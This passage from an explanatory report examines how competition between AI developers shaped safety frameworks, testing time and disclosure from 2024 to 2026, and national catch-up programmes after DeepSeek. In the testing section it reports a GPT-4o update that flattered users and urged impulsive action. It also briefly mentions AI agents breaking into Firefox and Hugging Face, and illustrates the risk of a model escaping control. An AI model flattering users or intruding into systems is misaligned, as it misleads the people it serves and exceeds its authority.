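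Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause from Max Tegmark and others. Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter asking for a pause. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped requiring tests of whether its models could spread disinformation and undermine democracy. That change did not involve the competitor clause, which shows that a developer can relax its rules without citing a rival.

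No developer is publicly known to have invoked any of these clauses. The lack of an announcement is fairly good evidence that OpenAI has not, because it promised to announce any adjustment, but it is weaker evidence about Google, which made no such promise. OpenAI may already have had grounds to use its clause, since GLM 5.3, the Chinese open-weight model that broke into Firefox, looks like the kind of release it had in mind. Anthropic never used its 2024 clause, but replaced the policy that contained it.

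### Anthropic gives up the pledge to pause

In 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay releases whenever its models' capabilities were growing faster than it could put the matching safeguards in place. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, treats the pause commitment as a central part of the original policy.

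On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the unconditional pledge. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what Anthropic planned to do regardless of other companies from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic would keep or improve its ASL-3 protections against weapons misuse whatever its rivals did, but it would not commit to following the stricter industry-wide recommendations on its own.

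What remains of the pledge concerns "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined in version 3.0 as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Whether Anthropic must delay such a model depends on its competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
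| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety case | Delay until its own precautions match or exceed theirs |
| At least one close competitor cannot make that case | No commitment to delay |
| Anthropic cannot tell which situation it is in | Use its best judgement |

Anthropic has also promised to make a significant effort to match any much better safeguard that a competitor introduces, if it can do so at similar or lower cost. It won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

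The third row describes a close race against a careless rival, the situation Armstrong and colleagues found most dangerous. It is also the most likely of the four. Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly level in December 2026, and no model has held a long lead since GPT-4. Anthropic did not define a "significant lead", and it would need to know about its rivals' unreleased models to be confident that it had one.

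The new policy is stricter than the 2024 clause in one respect. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and whether the benefits justify them. If it decides to go ahead largely because rivals are dangerous too, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. If it relies on that argument while industry-wide risk is high, it must also publish how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to press for regulation.

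### Anthropic's reasons and the replies

Anthropic mainly argued that society faces the combined risk from all developers. If one developer paused to add safeguards while others continued without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

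In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial had not settled the question. By the time such studies finish, developers have released stronger models. Second, governments had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the highest safety levels. According to a RAND report that Anthropic cited, security against the most capable states was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

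Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would betray the spirit of the policy. This explanation is reasonable but incomplete. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its tests for each new safety level before it trained models that needed the level below. It dropped that promise in March 2025, saying the requirement added unnecessary complexity, and began using ASL-3 safeguards two months later. When Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause in February 2026, the higher levels were still largely undefined, so it had not yet worked out what the pledge would require.

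The newsletter Transformer headlined its article on the change "The end of voluntary pauses". Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told Time that he understood the decision but worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment to set off an alarm. This seems to me the best objection. With a fixed threshold, however crude, employees and outsiders know when to ask why the company hasn't stopped, whereas with a Risk Report they have to assess an argument the company wrote itself.

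After readers asked for clarification, Anthropic (2026) added in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. In July it went a little further. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer even in situations that its commitments don't cover. It had always been free to do that, and a promise to consider something is very hard to break. Even without the pledge, Anthropic did pause some of its riskier training in the summer of 2026.

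### The rules since August 2026

Anthropic's version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, keeps the three commitments about competitors but changes when they apply. A model now counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic specified in July that the second test isn't met if progress is steady only because AI is making up for a slowdown elsewhere. It had also given the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports, and had narrowed the group of employees entitled to read them unredacted.

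OpenAI's position is less clear. In August 2026, after its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, OpenAI said it would rewrite its safety rules, Axios reported. On 1 September it classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it began releasing the model two days later. It limited the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

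In April 2025 OpenAI had not specified safeguards for the Critical level, and said it would halt development of such a model until it had. If it followed that rule, it must have specified them before it continued work on Astra. A company that decides what a danger level requires as it reaches that level can choose requirements it can meet, so it may never need a competitor clause. It is also unclear whether the April 2025 clause survived the rewrite.

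The frameworks now have some legal force. GovAI notes that the frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but they can still change it if they publish the new version and their reasons. Anthropic deals with such laws in a separate document and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary.

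### Realism or a race to the bottom

Competitor clauses make the most sense for misuse, because someone who wants help with a weapon needs only one model that will give it. If a rival already offers an equally capable model without safeguards, a second developer's filters may stop very few attackers and drive away legitimate customers. A company that admits this in advance is more honest than one that makes an absolute promise it expects to break.

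The argument is much weaker for accidents. Suppose two developers each run a model with an independent 10% chance of escaping control and causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 19%. If one developer makes its model safe, the chance falls by nine percentage points, to 10%. If the rival's model were already safe, the same work would lower the chance by ten points, from 10% to zero. A rival's carelessness therefore hardly reduces the value of taking care, yet neither Anthropic's 2024 clause nor OpenAI's was limited to misuse.

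OpenAI's floor offers less protection than it appears to. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 10, three developers might be at 8 when a fourth releases a dangerous model at 2. If the three all had OpenAI's clause, each could drop to 3 and still be more protective than the fourth, which would then have set the standard for everyone. Each would have to judge that its own change added little to the overall risk, but the three changes together could add a lot.

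Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals could work in the other direction. As in Fudenberg and Koh's assurance game, if every developer made that promise, they could all be careful, but they could also all be careless without breaking it, because none has to go first. The promise applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about every close competitor, so one secretive developer would release Anthropic from it.

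The evidence is mixed on how much a company can achieve by going first. Anthropic held back Claude in 2022, but OpenAI still launched ChatGPT. Anthropic's first safety framework had more influence. The company credits it with leading OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones, and says that some companies also copied its filters against biological weapons. Anthropic also applied ASL-3 without waiting for other companies and without excessive burden. This is only one company's account of its own influence, but it suggests that Anthropic gave up its unconditional pledge while going first was still practical and still had some effect on its rivals.

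## Testing time and safety reports under competition, 2024 to 2026

A safety framework can require a developer to test a model without specifying how long the testing should take. From 2024 on, former employees and unnamed testers accused OpenAI in particular of rushing its tests. Outsiders also complained that several companies published their safety reports late or not at all.

### One week for GPT-4o

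OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google opened its annual developer conference. The launch was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. According to a Washington Post investigation reprinted by the Sun Journal, OpenAI's leaders set the launch date and invited staff to a launch party before the checks for catastrophic risks began. Testers then squeezed those checks into a single week despite complaints from employees, and one insider said, "We basically failed at the process."

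OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, though it recognised the launch had been stressful for its teams. A member of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, said that a week had been enough to complete them but that this was "not the best way to do it". The team had rehearsed for weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. In April it had also agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

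The fallback was a sensible precaution, because the testers could reject the new version without making the company miss its date. But it could only help with problems the testers found within the week. The team had warned OpenAI's internal advisory group that it would have little time to study the results. The two sides agree on how long the tests took and disagree mainly about whether that was long enough. Many of the employees dismayed by the rush had expected GPT-4o to pass anyway.

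Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on the long-term risks of AI, resigned within days of the GPT-4o launch. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, said he had noticed a pattern of safety work being rushed to meet shipping dates. Saunders had left in February, before the GPT-4o tests, so his complaint concerns earlier products, while Leike's was about the company's priorities in general. Both statements support the claim that deadlines squeezed safety work, but neither shows that the deadlines were set because of a competitor. The launch date looks like an attempt to upstage Google, but that is only suggestive evidence that competition was the reason.

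The week of preparedness tests was only part of the testing. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes more than 100 outside red teamers (people who try to make a model misbehave), who spoke 45 languages between them. They worked with successive versions of the model from early March, about ten weeks before the launch, until late June, about six weeks after it. During those last six weeks, OpenAI held back some of the model's audio and video features.

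### From months to days

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that some testers were getting less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One current tester called this reckless and thought the company should be getting more cautious as its models improved.

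The comparison exaggerates the change, because OpenAI didn't spend all of those six months on testing, whereas the later figures count only the time that particular testers had. The published figures for OpenAI's models measure different things:

| Model | Who did the work | Time before launch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | OpenAI and outside testers | Six months, including research and revisions |
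| GPT-4o (2024) | More than 100 outside red teamers | About ten weeks, on successive versions |
| GPT-4o (2024) | OpenAI's preparedness team | One week |
| Models tested in early 2025 | Some staff and outside groups | Days, in some cases less than a week |

GPT-4o got either seven or seventy days of testing, depending on the source. Even so, the accounts of eight people are good evidence that the time for some important tests had shrunk. They are weaker evidence of the reason, because testers know their deadlines but are rarely present when managers set them.

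OpenAI told the Financial Times that automation had made its tests faster. This is plausible for tests in which software asks a model thousands of fixed questions and another program marks the answers. With enough computing power, tests that once took weeks can finish overnight. Automation helps much less when an expert has to spend days finding out what a new model can do, or when someone has to interpret a surprising result. Automated tests also cover only problems that someone anticipated.

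Outside testers sometimes got more time in 2026. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the American government had asked for time to assess the model's capabilities. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. A government could therefore get a leading developer to wait, at least briefly, even though the market was as competitive as when OpenAI rushed GPT-4o.

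### The update that flattered its users

Two weeks after the Financial Times report, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, completing the rollout on 25 April 2025. The update had passed OpenAI's automated tests, though some of its human testers had doubted it. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

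OpenAI explained the mistake frankly a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers with a set of reward signals. The update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People often approve of answers that agree with them, so the new signal probably weakened the main one, which had limited flattery. OpenAI had also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

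The update then went through several kinds of review:

- Automated tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, and of conversation and personality, generally gave good results.
- A small number of users tried the update, and they seemed to like it.
- The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with malicious users, and none measured sycophancy.
- Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Some of them were more worried about its changed tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy.

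OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based only on the experts' impressions. It released the update and later admitted that this was a mistake. By Sunday 27 April the problem was obvious. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

More testing time might not have helped, since OpenAI had the warning before the launch and gave it too little weight. In its explanation, the company mentioned neither a rival nor a deadline. Competition for users could have led OpenAI to give their approval more weight in the decision, but a company without competitors would also want users to like its product. The episode is a clear failure of pre-release testing, but there is no evidence that racing caused it.

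The episode weakens the argument that automation can make up for shorter tests. The update passed the automated tests, while the slow and subjective part of the review picked up a sign of the problem. OpenAI drew a similar conclusion. It promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when the metrics look good, to give hands-on testing more weight, and in some cases to add an early trial with volunteers. Some of these changes would slow launches.

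### OpenAI's code red

Competition affected OpenAI's plans in December 2025. Google had released Gemini 3 on 18 November to good results, and its Gemini app had reached 650 million monthly users. On 1 December Altman told staff he was declaring a "code red", the phrase Google had used about ChatGPT three years earlier. According to The Information's account of his memo, relayed by Goldman (2025) in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*, OpenAI would put more resources into improving ChatGPT and delay other projects, including its advertising plans. Altman also promised a new reasoning model (GPT-5.2) for the following week and said it had beaten Gemini 3 in the company's own evaluations.

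The memo is direct evidence that a rival's launch changed what OpenAI's staff worked on, but much weaker evidence about safety. By 1 December, the new model was already far enough along for OpenAI to compare it with Gemini 3. The people and money for ChatGPT came at least partly from other commercial projects, and Goldman reports no change to safety testing. Matching the evidence in Google's Green Lane slides would require a testing schedule from before Gemini 3's launch and one from after it.

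### Late and missing reports

A system card lets outsiders check some of a developer's work, but it comes too late to help anyone decide whether to use the model if the company publishes it weeks after the launch. Several companies did that in 2024 and 2025:

| Model or product | Public launch | Safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 days |
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
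| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025, as a preview | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | No system card | |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | None |

Google's delay drew the most criticism, because at the Seoul summit in 2024 it had promised to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. On 2 April 2025 a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before releasing it and that a report was coming. Google's six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) followed two weeks later. In it Google promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 models became generally available, and a separate report on dangerous capabilities "soon". Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that an expert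 on AI governance called the card "meager" and "worrisome". In August British lawmakers accused the company of a breach of trust, according to Fortune (2025).

Google's defence relied on calling the model a "preview". If a company must publish a full report only at general availability, it can let the public use a model for weeks before publishing one. Google had similarly called Bard an experiment in 2023. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 needed no system card because it wasn't a frontier model. Exempting minor models is reasonable, but each company decides for itself which of its models are minor.

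Google said it had finished its tests before the launch, and writing up results takes time, so a late report doesn't prove that the tests were late. However, a company that puts a model on sale before its report is ready has decided that the launch matters more than the report, and competition is one obvious reason for that choice. Competition can't be the whole explanation, because Google had at least as much reason to hurry in November 2025 as in March. Yet Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*, includes a card for Gemini 3 Pro dated the day of its launch. Between the two launches, Google faced months of criticism and the EU's rules on general-purpose models began to apply.

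### What two indices measured

The newest broad measure of disclosure is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), which scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. These cover the resources used to build a model (such as data, labour and computing power), the model and its release, and how people use it afterwards. The researchers asked companies to report on themselves, gathered the information for six that didn't, and let every company respond.

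The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41, close to the 37 of the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Among companies also scored in 2024, Mistral's score fell by 37 points, Meta's by 29, OpenAI's by 14, Google's by 6, Anthropic's by 5 and Amazon's by 2.

The drop in the average is weaker evidence of declining transparency than it seems. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* cautions that the researchers changed the indicators for the first time in 2025. They also added new companies, including xAI, that scored badly. The new questions could easily account for changes as small as Google's and Anthropic's, but the falls at Meta and Mistral are harder to explain that way. Some companies had also stopped disclosing specific facts they used to publish.

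Wan and colleagues infer from the wide spread of scores that transparency depends mostly on the priority a company gives it, not on industry-wide pressures. But they also found that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. They suspect these companies want to avoid a bad ranking and have little to gain from a very good one. The three most transparent companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses. Competition for customers who ask detailed questions before buying may well encourage disclosure.

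The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, grades safety practices more generally. The institute collected evidence on nine companies from public documents and a survey up to 3 June, and sorted it into 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged the grades. On a scale where an A is worth 4, Anthropic came first with 2.66, while OpenAI got 2.28 and Google DeepMind got 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). Those scores correspond to a C+ for Anthropic and a C for each of the other two. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

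OpenAI did best of all the companies in risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with various outside testers. This suggests that its testing didn't simply collapse, although a company can run more kinds of test and spend less time on each. The experts also told OpenAI to evaluate the risks of using a model internally before its staff use it widely. They found no procedure at xAI that connected a dangerous test result to the decision to release a model, so the number of days xAI spent on testing would have made little difference.

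These grades are informed opinions. The institute campaigns for slower AI development, and the experts chose their own weights. Their individual grades are confidential, so readers can't see how far they disagreed. No company got more than a C- for existential safety, meaning plans to keep much more powerful AI under control. Fortune (2025) reported that companies had received only Ds and Fs in this area in the previous edition, so there may have been a very slight improvement.

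### Why the cause is hard to establish

Developers now release more models, and many of them are modest updates. OpenAI made five major changes to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. A company that once tested one model for 26 weeks might now spend the same total time testing 13 updates for two weeks each. Two weeks may be enough for a small update, but small changes can combine badly, as they did in the sycophantic GPT-4o update. One lesson OpenAI drew from that update was that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch."

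Some safety reports have also become much longer. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was about 120 pages long, while Google's recent report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was six. Length is a poor measure of care, since a company can fill many pages with automated results, but reports this long are hard to reconcile with a claim that checks became less thorough everywhere.

The leaks also give a partial picture. Employees who think the tests were adequate have little reason to call a reporter, so the press hears mostly from unhappy ones. But confidentiality agreements discourage people from speaking, and in June 2024 current and former OpenAI employees publicly asked AI companies to release their workers from them. Even insiders may not know everything. A former OpenAI employee told the newsletter Obsolete that safety procedures were so compartmentalised that they could never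 tell what the company had promised or whether it had done it.

The most serious difficulty is that every frontier developer has had competitors throughout this period, so nobody can observe how long OpenAI would have tested GPT-4o if Google had not had a conference coming up. There is good evidence that OpenAI shortened some tests and that companies published several reports late, and reasonably good evidence that deadlines caused some of this. The evidence on whether the companies would have set easier deadlines without rivals is much weaker.

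### Evidence from structural biology

Economists have found a better comparison in structural biology. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins and deposit them in the Protein Data Bank, a public database. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. The database also records objective measures of each structure's quality, such as how fine a detail the experiment could resolve, so Hill and Stein could check whether teams did worse work when they were racing.

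They first predicted how many citations each protein structure would get, using facts known before the project began, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They called this prediction the structure's potential. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. Teams were 4 percentage points (60%) more likely to race each other to solve the high-potential structures. Researchers finished these structures more than two months sooner, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

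Hill and Stein checked whether promising proteins are simply harder to study by comparing structural genomics researchers, who have little interest in being first, with other researchers. Structural genomics researchers receive public money to deposit a wide variety of structures, and only about 20% of their structures appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other researchers'. If difficulty explained the poor quality of promising structures, it should have affected both groups equally. But structural genomics researchers spent more time on promising structures than on less promising ones, while other researchers spent less. The difference between the groups implies that competition cut more than four months, or about 20%, from the time researchers spent on promising structures, and lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

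Hill and Stein also compared human proteins with other proteins, because human proteins matter for medicine and so attract more competition. Human proteins were only 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and were no more complex by the available measures. Researchers spent about two months less on them, and the quality of the work was 0.2 standard deviations lower. This estimate of competition's effect is right only if competition is the sole reason for the difference in quality, which is difficult to prove.

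They then ran an experiment that asked 309 structural biologists to imagine having early results for a project. A random half read that a rival team was almost certainly working on the same thing, and the others read that this was unlikely. Those who expected a rival planned to finish sooner and to do fewer quality checks, such as repeating key experiments. The effect on checks was the less certain of the two (p = 0.041), and people may act differently on a real project. But because the researchers assigned the level of competition at random, hidden differences between easy and hard projects could not explain the result.

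The study makes it more plausible that competition shortens testing at AI companies, where being first is also valuable and competitors also hide their progress. The size of the effect may differ, however. An AI company can lose customers or be sued if its product fails, which gives it a reason to be careful that a biologist in a hurry may lack. AI also has no equivalent of the structural genomics groups, which would be a public body that trains frontier models without competing to release them first.

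Rushed work also differs in how easily it can be repaired. Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality by redoing the protein structures, at about $120,000 each, and Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic update in about a day because the model ran on its own servers, but a developer that has published a model's weights cannot recall the copies others have downloaded.

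## DeepSeek and national programmes to catch up, 2025 to 2026

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company then little known outside the industry, published the weights of R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, puts R1's reasoning on a par with that of OpenAI's o1. OpenAI had released the full version of o1 only the month before and ran it on its own servers, whereas anyone could download R1, change it and sell services built on it.

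### What the $5.6 million paid for

The claim that R1 had cost under $6 million to train startled Americans more than the model's ability did. That figure was for V3, the December 2024 model from which DeepSeek made R1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) lists 2.788 million GPU hours of training on Nvidia's H800 chips, which DeepSeek priced at an assumed rent of $2 an hour, for a total of $5.576 million. Nvidia had designed the H800 for China before Washington tightened its export controls in October 2023.

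DeepSeek's cost figure for V3 covers only the final training run, as the company stated. It excludes earlier research, experiments with other designs and data, salaries, and the price of buying the chips. At $30,000 each, for example, the cluster's 2,048 chips would have cost about $61 million. The figure also excludes the further training that turned V3 into R1, the model released in January, but 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* still applied it to R1 almost two years later.

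Within those limits, DeepSeek's figure is believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to estimate V3's training time and got 2.5 million GPU hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse, took 30.84 million hours according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), about eleven times DeepSeek's figure. Most of that difference comes from how many parameters each model uses to process a fragment of text. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion, while Meta's model uses all 405 billion, about eleven times as many. Both were trained on roughly 15 trillion fragments. Amodei told ChinaTalk in February 2025 that DeepSeek's costs fitted a trend in which a given level of ability gets about four times cheaper each year. He runs a competitor, but these figures can be explained without a bigger breakthrough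 than that trend implies.

On Monday 27 January, as DeepSeek's chatbot became the most popular free iPhone app in the United States, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. Investors had assumed that each better model would need many more of Nvidia's chips, and now doubted it. But V3's costs had been public for a month, so many of them must have been reacting to one another. Their doubts were also poorly founded, because a developer that can train a model cheaply may spend the savings on training a better one. Nvidia's shares recovered by June, and in October the company was worth $5 trillion. The sell-off was close to panic as defined earlier, because investors sold fast, on thin evidence, and the market later reversed itself, though the people who sold weren't necessarily the ones who bought back.

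### How American developers reacted

Chief executives rarely say publicly that a rival's launch will change their release dates, but Altman did so that Monday night. He wrote on X that R1 was impressive for its price and that OpenAI would deliver much better models. He added, "we will pull up some releases," The Hill reported.

He didn't name the releases. OpenAI launched a small reasoning model, o3-mini, four days later, but Altman had already promised on 17 January to release it within a couple of weeks. Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, is more likely to have been moved forward. OpenAI launched it on 2 February and published its system card 23 days later. That delay would fit a launch moved forward before the card was ready, but OpenAI never said it had changed the date. Windows Central reported that the company meant to keep to its research roadmap, so Altman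 may have meant that nearly finished products would come out a few weeks early.

OpenAI also said it was investigating whether DeepSeek had "distilled" its models, which means training a model on another model's answers. President Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call, and the investor Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's Sputnik moment. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that many claims about the threat to American leadership were greatly overstated, but that DeepSeek's releases made controls on chip exports more important than they had been a week earlier. He had already called for stronger controls a few weeks before. DeepSeek's own chief executive had given his argument some support by saying that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

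### From safety to winning

American policy began to change before the DeepSeek shock, which sent Nvidia's shares down in the last week of January. On 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1, Trump revoked Biden's executive order, ending the duty to report large training runs. Three days later he ordered officials to write a plan for keeping the United States dominant in AI.

DeepSeek was still on many delegates' minds when governments met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. They had discussed catastrophic risk at Bletchley, but the French hosts called this meeting the AI Action Summit and devoted much of it to investment. US Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. China signed the closing declaration, but the United States and Britain declined to. The 16 companies that had promised to publish safety frameworks by the summit faced no penalty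 for failing to do so.

Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, saying it would focus on dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime rather than bias or free speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Their work changed less than their names, since both bodies went on testing frontier models. But according to NIST, its parent standards agency, the administration also directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and assess the state of international competition, a job its predecessor hadn't had.

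That instruction came from the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*. The administration told agencies to remove rules that slowed AI down, speed up permits for data centres, encourage open-weight models and help American firms sell to allies. It also asked for research into how models work and tests of whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It did not require developers to test models before releasing them.

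David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, so every month counted. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a much better chip than the H800, to approved Chinese customers, a decision that is hard to reconcile with Sacks's concern. Trump still opposed a slowdown in September 2026, on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*).

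### What the catch-up programmes bought

In 2025 and 2026, governments announced far larger sums than Britain's £100 million of 2023, though much of the money belonged to private companies or foreign investors. Stargate and the Genesis Mission are American attempts to stay ahead rather than catch up, but other governments measured their own efforts against them.

| Programme | What its backers announced | Purpose | Early delivery |
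|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate (US, private) | $500 billion over four years, January 2025 | Data centres for OpenAI | First site, in Texas, running by September 2025 |
| Genesis Mission (US) | Executive order, November 2025, with no new money of its own | AI for science on government supercomputers | $320 million of investments, December 2025 |
| InvestAI (EU) | €200 billion, February 2025, including €20 billion for "gigafactories" | Four or five sites with about 100,000 advanced chips each | Legal basis in January 2026 |
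| France | €109 billion, mostly private, February 2025 | Data centres | Large campus near Paris, due to open from 2028 |
| Britain | Twentyfold rise in public AI computing by 2030, January 2025 | Research and start-ups | £225 million supercomputer with 5,448 chips, July 2025 |
| AI Plus (China) | AI agents and devices in over 70% use by 2027, August 2025 | Spreading AI through the economy | Separate state-backed fund of 60 billion yuan, from January 2025 |
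| South Korea | 260,000 Nvidia chips for government and industry, October 2025 | Domestic models and smarter factories | Five teams chosen to build models, three left after the first review in January 2026 |
| India | About $1.25 billion over five years, March 2024 | Cheap computing and Indian-language models | About 38,000 chips for hire, budget for 2025–26 cut from 20 to 8 billion rupees |
| Japan | About ¥1 trillion over five years, December 2025 | A domestic model for industry and robots | Support due to start in 2026 |
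| United Arab Emirates | Five-gigawatt campus, May 2025 | Hosting AI for American firms and the region | First 200 megawatts due in 2026 |
| Saudi Arabia | State-owned AI company, Humain, May 2025 | Data centres and Arabic models | American permission for up to 35,000 advanced chips, November 2025 |

The earliest results mostly came from projects already under way before DeepSeek became famous. Construction began on Stargate's Texas site in 2024, and Britain's previous government had ordered the supercomputer that opened in 2025. India had approved its programme ten months before R1 came out.

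The headline figures also can't be added up or ranked. Companies and private investors were to supply €150 billion of the EU's €200 billion. Stargate's $500 billion included no federal money, though Trump announced the project at the White House and promised help with permits. By November 2026 OpenAI's commitments to buy computing power had passed Stargate's original total, but most of that was still to be paid. Caixin Global (2026), summarising Stanford's AI Index, put private investment in American AI at $285.9 billion; India's five-year AI budget is less than 0.5% of that.

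Unlike most of the other national programmes, China's AI Plus has targets for how widely people use AI rather than for how good the best model is. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a strategy that some observers call "fast follow", in which China spends about ten years building its own chip industry, accepts models a year or two behind in the meantime, and tries to win on applications. If that is right, Beijing could think it was doing well while American officials thought China was losing.

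Some governments took DeepSeek as proof that a country could have a frontier model cheaply, but a comparison with Switzerland's Apertus suggests that DeepSeek's advantage lay in its engineers' knowledge, which the cost of chips doesn't reflect. Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open model, in September 2025. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, puts its training at about six million hours on Nvidia's H200 chips, more than twice what DeepSeek used for V3 and on better hardware. That would cost $12 million at the rental rate DeepSeek assumed. Apertus came nowhere near the leading models, though its makers had other priorities, including respecting website owners who opted out of AI training.

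A government that mainly wants a model that works well in its own languages can get one with much less computing by adapting an existing model. The developers of SEA-LION, a family of models for South-East Asia, trained Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama further for about 76,000 chip-hours, around 1% of what Apertus needed. They still depend on Meta for the base model. South Korea ruled out that kind of dependence in its contest for a national model, and in January 2026 it dropped Naver, the country's largest internet company, partly because Naver's entry used a component from Alibaba's Qwen.

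None of these programmes had put a model at the frontier, so they provide little evidence about whether catching up makes developers less careful about releases. Their effect on regulation is easier to see. In the week of the Paris summit, the European Commission announced InvestAI and dropped a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. The Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement on the law, which was probably true, but it might have kept trying a year earlier.

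### How far behind was China?

In April 2026 Stanford HAI reported, based on votes, that the gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed". At about the same time, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind the frontier, based on CAISI's test scores. The two findings are less contradictory than they seem because they use different measures.

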